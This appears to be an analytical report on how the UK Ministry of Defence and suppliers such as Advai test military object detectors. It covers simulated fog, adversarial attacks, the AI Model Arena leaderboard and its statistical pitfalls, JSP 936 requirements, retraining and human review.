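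How realistic a simulated scene looks is also a poor guide to whether the test is valid. Volunteers in the same study preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to the other group's in 93 per cent of comparisons, but it gave detectors no measurable advantage. Panwar and colleagues similarly found that, among methods for removing fog from pictures, the one that came closest to the original clear picture was not the best for detection.

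The evidence is better for using simulation to compare models. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, scored segmentation models on artificially damaged street scenes and on real scenes in bad conditions. Averaged over all types of damage, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. Artificial frost, at 0.68, was a better guide to performance in real fog than artificial fog was.

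Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is a reliable stand-in for real damage overall. That is fair for ranking models, but a ranking is not enough to set an operating boundary. Suppose three detectors find 95, 92 and 90 per cent of vans in simulated fog and 80, 77 and 75 per cent in real fog. The correlation is perfect, yet all three detectors meet the commander's requirement only in the simulator and would fall short at the gate.

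Real fog is awkward to test in because testers can't control its density, light and traffic often change with it, and, as Mohamed and Huang point out, fewer people and vehicles are out in it. A tester probably can't measure the whole curve in the field, but even one or two real measurements near the proposed boundary would show whether the simulated curve is roughly right. The Ministry of Defence is better placed than most customers to park vans in bad weather and take those measurements.

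### Can attacks set ordinary limits?

Advai calls adversarial changes "a reliable method of assessing general robustness to natural vulnerabilities". If that were true, a tester could save work by running one attack instead of hundreds of weather tests.

The best support for it comes from Ford and colleagues, who studied random noise. Suppose that a model's errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. If noise of size s in each pixel value causes errors at a rate m, the nearest error is at a distance

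d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative curve. With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, d is about 0.23. In a tiny picture made of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy version is about 5.5 away from the original, so the nearest error is more than twenty times closer than the noise.

The formula can also predict the error rate in noise from the distance to the nearest error. If an attack finds the nearest error 0.46 away, the predicted error rate in the same noise drops from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million. Real neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but several that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the predicted relationship, so Advai's case is reasonable for sensor noise.

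This method depends on the attack finding the nearest error, or one close to it. A weak attack, such as the single-step attack on DETR, will miss that error and overestimate the distance to it, which makes the operating boundary too wide.

The damage also has to behave like random noise, and fog doesn't. It shifts every distant part of the picture towards the same pale grey, often by a large amount. In the example above, fog changed a pixel by 0.36, which is 36 times the limit of 0.01 that Advai used in its study for the NCSC. A detector that withstood every possible change of up to 0.01 would also withstand any fog within that limit, but such fog would be too thin for anyone to notice.

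Attacks might still help if the detectors that resist them best also tended to do best in fog. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 61 object detectors and finds no correlation between their scores under attack and their worst scores on damaged pictures. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because nearly all the detectors failed on a few effects, including one kind of fog and some motion blur, so their worst scores hardly varied. The same comparison finds a strong correlation between performance on ordinary pictures and on damaged ones. On that evidence, mAP on ordinary pictures is a better guide to performance in bad weather than an attack is. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) leaves attacks out of its survey of damage tests because of their "fundamentally different nature and objectives".

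Advai's claim can be read more charitably, because it attributes the method's reliability to the constraints that a tester can place on the search. A tester who allows only realistic changes, such as fog density, darkness and camera angle, would be searching for the mildest combination that makes the detector fail. This would be a good way to explore 625 combinations without testing them all, but the result would still be a worst case. Thin fog at dusk with the camera tilted four degrees might defeat the detector, and a commander would need to know how often that happens before restricting the camera's use. Advai itself warns against overly strict boundaries, although its concern is that they would stop a system from adapting to new data.

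Advai describes adversarial testing as the "gold standard" for stress-testing AI. That is defensible for security, but testing a model in fog is a better way to find its limits in fog, and attacks are most useful there for suggesting what else to test. Advai could make a much stronger case by publishing, for several detectors, the limits it predicted from attacks beside the limits it measured in real weather.

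### Germany's safeAI-kit

IABG, a German company that advises on defence projects, has a similar product that focuses less on attacks. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex on the European Defence Agency's website, describes IABG's safeAI-kit for testing object detectors and other models. The customer supplies labelled pictures, information about the test scenarios and black-box access to the model. IABG analyses the data and the model's performance, robustness, explainability and uncertainty, and gives the customer a report. Most of the methods need no further access, which makes the kit easier to use on a supplier's product than a white-box attack.

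IABG's *AI Assurance* adds that the company helps customers define thresholds and release criteria based on their intended use of the system, and monitors the system after release. Advai's procedure includes much of the same work. Like Advai's catalogue entries, these accounts describe a service but give no model results, so they don't show which company finds boundaries more accurately.

Advai and IABG differ on standards. Advai (2024) called standardised assurance a "pipedream" for the time being and saw successful assurance as highly customised. IABG is leading work on an international standard for uncertainty in AI systems, due by early 2028. *SafeAI-Kit* (Eisl, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2025) also makes uncertainty central to its presentation of the toolkit.

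Uncertainty testing checks whether a model's confidence is justified. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.9. If 90 are right on a clear day but only 60 in fog, the operator will trust the detector too much in fog. A confidence score comes with every box, whereas a visibility limit helps only if somebody at the gate is measuring visibility.

But a van that the detector misses has no box, and so no score. This gap is serious because missed vehicles were the main problem in the lightest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated. The detector found fewer vehicles than in clear air, but the share of its boxes that were right stayed at about 81 or 82 per cent, so an operator watching the screen would have seen nothing wrong. A monitor that assesses the quality of the whole picture, as in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, could raise an alert even when there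 are no boxes, and a guard could then watch the road instead of the screen.

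## The AI Model Arena: testing rival suppliers' models side by side

The AI Model Arena is the Ministry of Defence's attempt to compare rival suppliers' AI models, of many kinds, under the same conditions. For example, a commander buying a detector for a gate would want to test every supplier's model on the same vans in the same fog. The Arena has given Advai its most public role in defence.

### From the Royal Navy to DAIC

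The Arena grew out of an exercise in which the Royal Navy worked with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) to compare suppliers' models. Very little about that exercise is public. The Ministry of Defence writes that such tests support more confident procurement decisions, but gives no date, task, number of suppliers or scores. Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement* reports that this particular exercise strengthened confidence and reduced risk. That may be true, but the ministry was describing the approach in general.

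Other projects by the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) give some idea of how the exercise may have worked. ACE's *Proving the value of the Royal Navy’s AI roadmap* describes two studies for the navy's AI team. One looked for signs of wear in oil and debris from helicopter engines, and the other tried to get more out of the signals that existing equipment collects, to help the navy detect and track drones. Different suppliers worked on each problem, so the studies did not compare suppliers. In another project, ACE did compare four suppliers' tools, by replaying recorded maritime sensor data as if it were live. Testers could run every tool on the same scenario and repeat it as often as they liked.

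DAIC announced the Arena on 10 November 2025 as a pilot, in partnership with Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund that backs technology with security uses. DAIC wanted the Arena running by its March 2026 conference, and met that date according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells about contracts for military AI. The platform was certainly open to suppliers by September 2026, when the ministry advertised a competition on it.

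### How a comparison works

Each comparison starts from a use case, such as detecting objects or retrieving information. According to Fawcett, Advai and the customer design tests to produce the evidence needed for a buying decision. Suppliers then submit trained models through a common application programming interface (API), a fixed way for programs to exchange data. The tests are identical for every model, and a dashboard shows the results on live leaderboards. The Ministry of Defence says that suppliers get feedback so they can improve their models, and that it bases the evaluations on requirements such as JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI.

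Fawcett's list of test categories leaves out performance, the first of the ministry's four, but the same post includes it later, so the difference is probably in presentation.

Neither account explains how the categories are combined into a ranking, and the method can decide the winner. Suppose detector A finds 96 per cent of vans on clear days, 80 per cent in fog and 40 per cent under attack, while detector B finds 90, 84 and 70 per cent. If the three conditions count equally, B wins 81 to 72. If clear days count for 80 per cent and the other two for 10 per cent each, A wins 88.8 to 87.4. The customer should therefore fix the weights before seeing any scores, or someone could choose them to favour a particular supplier.

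Giving every supplier the same test also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A ministry spokesperson told DSEI Gateway News that the platform assesses every supplier automatically against the same criteria. According to the article, the tests will use either open-source data or data from the ministry. If the data is open-source, a supplier may already have trained its model on some of the test pictures, perhaps unknowingly. A detector that finds 99 per cent of the vans it has seen before and 90 per cent of the rest would score 91.8 per cent if it had already seen a fifth of the test vans. Ministry data that no supplier has seen would avoid this problem, although a company with earlier defence work would still have had more military pictures to train on.

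### Claims about speed

The ministry says the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once. Advai's Fawcett claims that a customer can evaluate up to 20 times more models than in a traditional pilot, in half the time and at lower cost, with richer evidence.

The ministry's figure describes capacity and is easy to believe, because running automated tests on 100 detectors takes more computers but not many more people. Advai's figure depends on what a traditional pilot involves, which Fawcett doesn't specify. If a pilot normally compares five models, 20 times as many would be 100, matching the ministry's figure, but that may be a coincidence.

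Fawcett gives no evidence for the comparison. The post appeared in November 2025, four months before the Arena was due to open, so the figures can't describe its actual use. They might come from the Royal Navy exercise, but Fawcett doesn't say so. A pilot also involves work that the Arena leaves for later, such as connecting the model to military equipment and finding out whether soldiers can use it. Somebody will probably still have to do that work for the models that do well, which would use up some of the time saved.

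### The drone swarm competition

The best example of the Arena in use is the competition that the Ministry of Defence advertised on 3 September 2026. Its sponsor, Taskforce RAID, wants object detectors for autonomous drones. Suppliers had to register on both the Arena and the Commercial X Dynamic Market, a list of companies eligible to compete for certain defence contracts.

| Stage | Dates | What happens |
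|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 September to 11 October 2026 | Suppliers' models attempt the detection task on a set dataset |
| 2 | 14 to 30 October 2026, with evaluations afterwards | Remaining suppliers work with military users and more representative data |
| 3 | Early 2027 | Chosen suppliers develop models rapidly and show that they are suitable for further joint work |

The ministry called these dates indicative. They left two working days between the end of Stage 1 and the start of Stage 2. That is feasible if software does the scoring, but it would give a specialist very little time to attack the leading models by hand or check why they did well.

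A copy of the Ministry of Defence notice on Stotles, a commercial tender-tracking site, lists a value of £2.5 million and a closing date of 15 September. The government's own summary of the procurement gives no value, so the sum is less certain than the dates. It is also unclear whether the money is for one supplier or several, and whether it covers all three stages.

By early December 2026 the ministry had apparently published no ranking, number of entrants or list of suppliers in Stage 2. The Stage 2 evaluations may still have been under way, so the lack of results is not suspicious in itself. The ministry may never publish them. Pollard, a minister, said in a written answer to Parliament about a cyber-defence project (*Electronic Warfare*, 2026) that the ministry does not routinely comment on how its AI projects perform, because the details could harm national security.

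The United States has been more open about a comparable contest for whole drones. UAS Vision's *British Company Tops Leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* reports that soldiers and officials tested systems from more than two dozen makers in mission scenarios at Fort Benning, Georgia. The Pentagon's programme posted the scores on its website. Skycutter, a London company, came first with 99.3 points, about 12 ahead of second place, and won delivery orders. A drone's score probably reveals less than a detailed account of when a detector fails, so the ministry has some reason to be more secretive. But it could still publish how many models entered, how many targets the test contained and how far apart the top scores were.

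### Is this benchmarking?

In his post, Fawcett writes that a traditional benchmark scores models on a narrow, fixed dataset, and that developers can train a model to do well on it without making the model reliable. The Arena instead uses "scenario-based evaluation", which tests a model with imperfect data, changing conditions and attempts to deceive it, to find out how and where it fails.

Those features are good for a test, but the Arena is still a benchmark, because it gives every model the same tests and puts the scores on a leaderboard so that people can compare them. Researchers already have benchmarks that include damaged pictures and attacks, such as *REOBench* and *SemSegBench & DetecBench*. In its announcement, the ministry says the tool can automate evaluation against "Defence benchmarks", and DASA lists "independent verification and benchmarking" among Advai's tools and achievements.

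The label matters because the known weaknesses of benchmarks would apply to the Arena too, including the one Fawcett describes, that developers learn to do well on the test. This could happen with foggy and attacked pictures as easily as with clear ones if every supplier faces the same set for four weeks. The ministry's notice refers to a "Stage 1 dataset", which suggests that at least that stage of the swarm competition was a benchmark in the traditional sense.

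A scenario could also change in response to a model's answers. If a drone's detector misses a truck, for example, the drone may fly on and take different pictures from those it would have taken had it turned to look. To test this, the Arena would have to run the detector inside a simulator that responds to its answers. Two detectors would then start in the same situation but soon receive different pictures, so their tests would not be strictly identical. Fawcett promises both identical tests and evolving situations without explaining how the two are compatible. Keeping the starting conditions and scoring rules the same would be a reasonable compromise, though each run would give a noisier measurement.

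### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even if every supplier were honest and every picture realistic, a model could come first on a leaderboard partly through luck. The more models there are, the luckier the winner is likely to be.

Imagine 100 suppliers with equally good detectors, each of which would find 90 per cent of vans in the long run. The testers score each detector on its own random sample of 1,000 vans. The typical error in a score is

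√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or about 0.95 of a percentage point. These errors roughly follow a normal curve, and the highest of 100 random draws from such a curve is on average 2.51 typical errors above the middle. The winner's expected score is therefore about

90 + 2.51 × 0.95 ≈ 92.4 per cent.

The winner's score would be about 2.4 points too high. (The normal curve slightly overstates the effect, and an exact calculation gives a figure nearer 2.3.) The ministry would expect this detector to miss 76 vans in every thousand, but it would miss 100. The lowest-placed detector would score between 87 and 88 per cent, nearly five points below the winner, even though all 100 products were equally good.

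Each score, taken on its own, is a fair estimate of that detector's recall, but the highest score tends to overstate recall because it was selected for being the highest. The table shows the expected overstatement, in percentage points, for other numbers of models and vans.

| Equally good models entered | 1,000 vans for each | 10,000 vans for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
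| 100 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The Arena's main selling point is that it can take 100 models instead of a handful, but comparing more models makes this error larger. A wider search is also more likely to include a really good model, so the larger error is no reason to test fewer. But a customer who compares more models should also use a larger test.

Real detectors will differ in quality, and luck hardly matters if one is far ahead. Luck matters most when several good products are close together, which is likely if many suppliers have adapted the same open-source models. Suppose one detector has a true recall of 91 per cent and the other 99 have 90 per cent. If each is tested on 1,000 vans, the best detector comes first in fewer than one contest in ten and finishes in the top 20 in almost six in ten.

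The ministry plans to select suppliers over several rounds, which is a sensible response to this problem. A long shortlist is much more likely than a single winner to include the best model. Testers can then score the shortlisted models on new vans, where luck from the first round no longer counts. In the example with equal detectors, the first-round winner's expected score on 1,000 new vans is 90 per cent.

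Stage 2 of the swarm competition could provide this second measurement, because its data are meant to be more representative. However, the suppliers will have changed their models by then. If a model scores 92 per cent in Stage 1 and 90 per cent in Stage 2, the first score may have been lucky, the new pictures may be harder, or the changes may have made the model worse. Running the unchanged Stage 1 version on the Stage 2 pictures would help to separate these causes and take almost no extra work.

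### Shared pictures and repeated entries

In the Arena, all the models face the same vans instead of separate random samples. If the set happens to contain many easy vans, every score rises, which doesn't favour anyone. Only the luck that differs between detectors can affect the ranking. If the correlation between any two detectors' scores is r, the winner's expected exaggeration falls from 2.4 points to about

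2.4 × √(1 − r).

When r is 0.5, it is about 1.7 points. The ranking is therefore more reliable than it would be with separate samples. But if the whole set is too easy, all the recall figures will be too high, and comparing the detectors with one another won't reveal this.

A shared set also lets testers look at the vans on which two detectors, A and B, disagree. Suppose A finds 920 vans out of 1,000 and B finds 900. If 40 vans were found only by A and 20 only by B, the typical error in the difference is about √(40 + 20) ≈ 8 vans, so A's lead of 20 is fairly good evidence that it is better. If 90 were found only by A and 70 only by B, the typical error is about 13 vans, and the same lead is much weaker evidence. A leaderboard that shows only the totals leaves out these counts, so readers can't tell the two cases apart. With 100 models, some pairs will also show a convincing lead by chance.

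Repeated submissions make the winner's score less reliable. A supplier could enter ten versions of a detector that are equally good but make different mistakes, and keep the best score. Under the assumptions of the first example, that score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. If all 100 suppliers did this, the winning score would be the highest of 1,000 and about 3 points too high. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect would usually be smaller.

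Suppliers who learn from each score can distort the results more. A developer might change a setting, submit the model, keep the change if the score rises and undo it if the score falls. Some of the changes the developer keeps will be real improvements, but others will only help the model detect those 1,000 vans. After many rounds, the developer has in effect trained the detector on the test without seeing any of the test pictures. The developer needn't intend to cheat, because this is also the normal way to improve a model.

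The ministry wants suppliers to use feedback to improve their models, and Fawcett says the leaderboards are live, so the Arena's purpose itself creates the risk. The usual solution is to let suppliers practise on one set of pictures, with as much feedback as they like, and then test each supplier only once on a second set. Limiting the number of entries or publishing only rounded scores would also help. Neither the ministry's announcement nor Fawcett's post mentions a separate final test or a limit on entries. These may exist, since a short public description could easily leave them out, and any supplier thinking of entering should ask.

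### Security scores and access to the model

Security is harder to test identically across models, because a competent attacker tailors the attack to the target. The strength of the Arena's security tests depends on how much of each model the suppliers hand over.

Fawcett's phrase about submitting models through a common API could describe two arrangements. Suppliers might upload the whole model, including its internal numbers, which would let Advai compute gradients and run white-box attacks. Or they might let the platform send pictures to the model and receive boxes in return, which would limit Advai to black-box attacks. Suppliers have commercial reasons to prefer the second arrangement, since the internal numbers may be their most valuable property.

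The easiest security test to run uses pictures altered in advance to fool other models. Every entrant can take it and the scores are easy to compare, but they can be badly misleading. The DINO detector, for example, mostly withstood such pictures but did very badly against a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the model itself. An Arena that used only pre-altered pictures might rank DINO near the top for security, even though an enemy who captured a drone carrying the model would find it easy to defeat.

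Advai could imitate a real attacker more closely by sending each model many slightly different versions of each picture and learning from its outputs. If an attack takes 10,000 attempts per picture and the test has 1,000 pictures, each model has to process 10 million pictures. At 25 pictures a second, this would take about four and a half days, which would fit into a four-week stage if the platform ran all the models at once. The attack would still miss weaknesses that can be found only by examining the model's internals.

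White-box attacks are faster to run but harder to automate properly. Standard software will work on many detectors, but a supplier may have added a defence, such as JPEG compression, that makes the gradient unreliable. The model will then score well until a specialist studies the defence and adapts the attack. If this takes three days per model, 100 models will take 300 working days. Advai could more realistically run automatic attacks on all the entrants and keep the specialist work for the few that reach a later stage.

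Unequal access also gives suppliers a reason to hand over as little as possible, because a supplier that hands over its whole model faces the strongest attacks and may rank below a rival that allows only queries. The ministry could prevent this by requiring the same access from everyone, or by ranking security only among models that Advai attacked with the same access. At the least, each security score should come with a note of what the attacker knew, how much it could change and how many attempts it had, so that ministry officials can tell a strong detector from one that had an easy test.

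### From the leaderboard to a purchase

The Arena replaces an early step in buying a model, in which officials read suppliers' proposals and decide which deserve attention. Other ministry competitions still begin that way. UK Defence Innovation's *Project Panoptes competition document* requires suppliers to submit a written proposal first, and they too must ask to join the Commercial X Dynamic Market. A detector's score on 1,000 vans is much better evidence than a description of how well it should work, so the Arena is an improvement even if its leaderboard is noisy.

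A good score doesn't guarantee an order. The ministry's spokesperson said only that results would "inform potential exploitation routes" for suppliers that do well. The ministry may send these suppliers into existing programmes such as the Defence Tech Scaler, and procurement teams will then investigate further. Shephard's *UK drone suppliers call for clearer route from trials to contracts* reports that Quantum Systems, a drone company, wants the ministry to explain how a successful demonstration can lead to a funded order, because smaller firms commit substantial resources to military trials. Entering a model on a website should cost them less than sending people and aircraft to an exercise, but Stage 2 of the swarm competition requires much more of their time.

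A good score also doesn't clear a model for use. The ministry's announcement places the Arena before the more comprehensive tests that precede deployment, and Government Transformation likewise calls it an early-stage filter. But the announcement also says the automated approach will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. If that were already true, the later tests would be unnecessary. The description of the Arena as an early filter fits its design better, because a ranking shows which model did best but not whether it is good enough to use. For example, if all 100 entrants found between 50 and 60 per cent of enemy vehicles, one would still rank first.

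In the swarm competition, much remains to be tested after a model wins, because a detector's score doesn't measure the performance of the whole drone or the swarm. Three drones with unrelated detectors, each missing 10 per cent of vehicles, would all miss the same vehicle about once in 1,000 times. If all three carry the winning detector and see the vehicle from similar angles, they could all miss it nearly one time in ten. The notice also doesn't specify whether the drones will carry weapons. A single ranking can't serve both armed and reconnaissance drones, because a false alarm could kill somebody in the first case but may only waste a few minutes of flight in the second.

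A tool's use can also change after testing. Hogan Lovells gives the fictional example of Raven Assist, which the armed forces buy to help analysts sort large amounts of sensor data. A contractor later connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The firm argues that the Arena might expose some weak points early, and recommends using it to examine integration risks as well as to compare scores. But it also argues that no test before deployment can settle the questions that arise once several organisations rely on a tool. An Arena score for sorting sensor data would not have covered Raven Assist's new role, and somebody would have had to notice the change before the tool could be tested for it.

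## When a test result supports a decision to use a system

Suppose a detector finds 92 per cent of the vehicles in a test, and an officer has to decide whether to fly it on a drone. The score supports that decision only if five other claims are true:

1. The test covers the conditions in which the drone will fly.
2. The attacks that the testers tried are as strong as the enemy's.
3. The model on the drone is the one that the testers tested.
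4. The rest of the system, including the people who use it, behaves as the testers assumed.
5. The tester is competent and independent.

The officer also needs a standard to compare the score with. A detector that finds 92 per cent of missile launchers may be excellent if it replaces a lookout who finds 80 per cent, but inadequate if the drone has to find every one.

The argument requires all five claims to be true. If the officer is 90 per cent sure of each, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If any claim is false, the detector may still work just as well in conditions that nobody tested, but the officer can no longer rely on the test as a reason to think so.

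*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which concerns American defence, proposes writing such claims down, attaching the evidence to each, and keeping them up to date while the system is in use. An officer could then at least see which claims have no evidence.

### What JSP 936 requires

The British rules are in JSP 936. Its first part, the directive, is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (version 1.1, November 2024). The ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but no newer version seems to have appeared by early December. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice.

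The directive relies on the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend a system to work. The approved domain is the environment in which the AI has shown acceptable performance (paragraph 177), which is close to what Advai calls an operating boundary. The directive defines "robust" more narrowly than most research does, as able to respond appropriately to inputs outside the intended design (paragraph 73). The main testing requirements are below. Paragraph numbers come from the plain-text copy of *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policies.

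| Subject | What a project team has to do | Force | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Set targets for the operating context and show that the AI meets them, with more confidence where failure would be worse | Must | 76 |
| Robustness | Test across the domain, including its edges, and show safe behaviour outside it | Must | 170, 171 |
| Security | Analyse threats, including inputs meant to mislead the model, and tell the risk owner about known weaknesses that remain | Must | 79, 81, 197 |
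| Data | Keep separate data for training, testing and final verification | Must | 158 |
| Sufficiency | Support the claim that the testing was enough, for example by measuring how much of the domain it covered | Should | 173 |
| Updates | Test both old and new behaviour after an update | Must | 172 |
| Use | Monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance | Must | 179, 180 |

Sufficiency is the weakest row. A team must test, but the specific instruction to show that it has tested enough is only good practice. Paragraph 6 partly makes up for this by requiring the people who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate.

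The directive doesn't set scores or a number of test cases. That is reasonable for rules that cover everything from personnel software to weapons, but a supplier can't learn from them whether it needs 400 vans or 4,000. Other documents give more detail. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, DAIC's AI Practitioner's Handbook indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design, evidence and assure AI in practice. *Supporting Resources*, from a research project with Dstl, describes the second part of JSP 936 as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk and says the toolkit is not currently available to the public.

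The directive's "must" requirements are also less strict than they sound. The cover note describes the directive as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Paragraphs 17 and 18 let a team that can't comply adapt the requirements, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. A claim that a system complies with JSP 936 is therefore of little use to a buyer without a list of the exceptions. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) is a report on the practical difficulties of putting the directive into effect.

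### Who accepts the risk

Under JSP 936, someone in the Ministry of Defence accepts the risk, rather than the tester or the supplier. How senior that person is depends on how serious the risk is. The ministry sends critical ethical risks to its Second Permanent Secretary, one of its most senior officials, or exceptionally to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, while moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation concerned, such as a branch of the armed forces. Each of these organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it (paragraph 102).

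The rating should reflect the risk that remains when the safeguards are "working as intended" (paragraph 88). If the testers try only weak attacks, the team may rate that risk as moderate and approve the system locally, when a better attack would have led to a rating high enough to send the decision to a committee. The committee, which might have asked about the attacks, then never reviews the case.

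JSP 936 doesn't generally require anyone outside the ministry to test a system. Teams must bring in outside support where their own staff lack the competence (paragraph 186), and large or ethically risky projects should have independent ethics assurance (paragraph 105). A separate team is supposed to verify a model's performance on data kept for that purpose (paragraph 156), but that team can work for the same department. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), Pollard said that AI bought from suppliers has to meet the same standards as AI developed in the ministry. He added that the ministry would "look to leverage" outside assurance companies, which expresses an intention to use companies like Advai but doesn't commit the ministry to doing so.

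### Conditions and attacks that nobody tried

War produces conditions that testers did not think to list, and an enemy creates some of them on purpose. Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* makes this objection to ASGARD, a British project that uses AI to find targets. The campaign group accepts that such a system may find tanks on an open plain in an exercise, but argues that most fighting happens in complicated urban areas. techUK, a trade body whose members include suppliers, also warns in *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* that models fail in ways that the first evaluation missed.

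A test doesn't have to cover everything if the system can recognise when it has left the tested conditions. Imagine that a drone spends a fifth of its time outside them, and that its detector finds 92 per cent of vehicles inside and 50 per cent outside. Its average is 83.6 per cent. Now add a monitor that notices three-quarters of the time outside and hands the search to a person. During the time when the drone still relies on the detector, it finds

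(0.80 × 92 + 0.05 × 50) / 0.85 ≈ 89.5 per cent.

This is a good reply if the monitor works. Fog is easy to detect, but the monitor may not flag a new kind of camouflage net that defeats the detector. Testers therefore have to test the monitor too, on conditions its developers did not choose.

Simulated conditions need a separate check. Paragraph 163 advises teams to validate synthetic data from the AI's point of view, because a model can rely on different features than a person does. The artificial fog experiments support this advice, since fog that looked more realistic to people didn't help the detectors.

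The claim about attacks is harder to justify. Testers can try only the attacks they know or can invent, so they can't prove that no better attack exists. Earlier defences have failed against adaptive attacks, so a pass may mean little. An enemy may have months to work on a captured drone, and needs to succeed only once.

But the officer doesn't need that proof. Enemies also have limited time and skill, and their pattern has to work on a moving vehicle in bad light. Testing laboratories rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a skilled person with stated tools, without claiming that it is unbreakable. A tester could similarly report that a detector resisted two weeks of attacks by three specialists who had full access to the model and could use any pattern they could print. The officer could compare that with what intelligence staff believe about the enemy, which a bare "pass" for security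 wouldn't allow.

JSP 936 requires teams to analyse "reasonable" threats and consider misleading inputs, but no paragraph specifically requires an attack adapted to the model's own defences. A team that tested the model only with pictures altered to fool other models could probably argue that it had complied, at least for a low-risk system.

### A drone's detector retrained after its test

Armed forces have good reasons to change a model after testing it. Without retraining, detectors would become outdated as the vehicles they look for change. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data. DASA's account of Advai's work also includes a system for retraining models in the field.

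Consider an invented case. A drone's detector finds 920 of 1,000 test vehicles, including 90 of the 100 photographed in snow. The ministry approves it. That summer the enemy starts to hide vehicles under a new kind of net, and a unit retrains the detector on several hundred recent pictures. Someone runs the old test again and gets this result:

| Test vehicles | Found before retraining | Found after retraining |
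|---|---|---|
| In snow (100) | 90 | 65 |
| Elsewhere (900) | 830 | 870 |
| All (1,000) | 920 | 935 |

The total score has improved, but the detector has become much worse in snow. Training a model on new pictures can overwrite what it learned from old ones, and researchers call the extreme form of this catastrophic forgetting. An officer who sees only the total will approve a drone that fails in winter. Paragraph 172 names this danger and requires teams to check existing behaviour as well as the intended improvement. To do so properly, they need a minimum score for every important condition.

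The security result goes out of date in a less obvious way. Suppose that an attack computed for the original detector hid 40 of every 100 vehicles, and that the same altered pictures hide only 12 from the retrained one. The drop may only mean that the pictures no longer match the model, and a new attack computed against the retrained detector might hide 45. Winter and colleagues saw a comparable gap when they moved an attack between two implementations of the same detector. Old attack pictures are therefore a poor test of security after retraining, although old ordinary pictures are still a good test of performance.

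The other claims in the argument can fail too. The old test pictures may not show the new nets, so testers need new pictures. If the unit compresses the retrained model to fit the drone's small computer, the results from a large computer may not apply, and paragraph 175 requires someone to analyse the difference. Operators who learned how the old detector behaved may trust the new one when they shouldn't.

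A defender of rapid updates could answer that the officer should approve the retraining process and not each model. If the unit always follows the same steps, and 20 successive versions have passed a full test, the next one will probably pass as well. This is a good argument, and it is possible to calculate its strength. If n versions out of n have passed, the officer can be 95 per cent confident that the true pass rate is at least

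0.05^(1/n).

For 20 versions, the figure is about 86 per cent, so as many as one version in seven might still fail. The calculation also assumes that future retraining will resemble past retraining. That assumption is least likely to hold when the enemy has just changed tactics and the unit is in a hurry.

It is probably best to run automatic checks on every version and have specialists attack the model after any large change. The Ministry of Defence requires a new ethical risk assessment when "material changes" alter a project's risks (paragraph 86), but it doesn't define the term for this purpose. Someone would have to decide in advance how much retraining counts as a material change, because weekly retraining would otherwise either overwhelm the approval process or bypass it.

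The ministry also needs a contractual right to retest. Paragraph 203 advises teams to consider long-term access to data, algorithms and models when they write a contract, but doesn't require them to obtain it. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that standard defence contracts don't provide the data rights and continuing assurance needed for AI. Without those rights, an officer may know that the model has changed but be unable to find out how.

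### What a human reviewer can and can't catch

The detector's weaknesses matter even if a person checks its output before anyone acts on it, according to the argument Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal makes in *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (Laboratory for AI Security Research, 2025). Nelson argues that the model itself has to be robust and that human review should be one safeguard among several. He accepts that human oversight is necessary, because a person has to be accountable, and that it works well for slow, low-risk tasks. But he says people can't keep up with fast systems or correct errors they don't see, and they may rely on an AI-generated explanation that hides the real fault.

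The strongest argument against relying on a reviewer to catch a detector's errors is that the reviewer doesn't see all of them. If a detector finds 920 vehicles out of 1,000, a reviewer who checks its boxes can reject some false boxes but can't restore the 80 vehicles that have no box. A printed pattern that hides a van from the detector also hides it from this reviewer. The reviewer could watch the whole video instead, but then the detector would save no work.

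Review should do better with wrong labels. Suppose one box in 100 labelled "military vehicle" actually contains a civilian lorry, and a careful reviewer spots nine out of ten such errors. One in 1,000 gets through. If the reviewer looks properly at only half the boxes and accepts the rest, the rate is

0.01 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.0055,

or more than five in 1,000. Drone Wars argues that faster targeting reduces people to "merely rubber-stamping" the machine's output. In this example, rubber-stamping half the boxes removes half the benefit of review.

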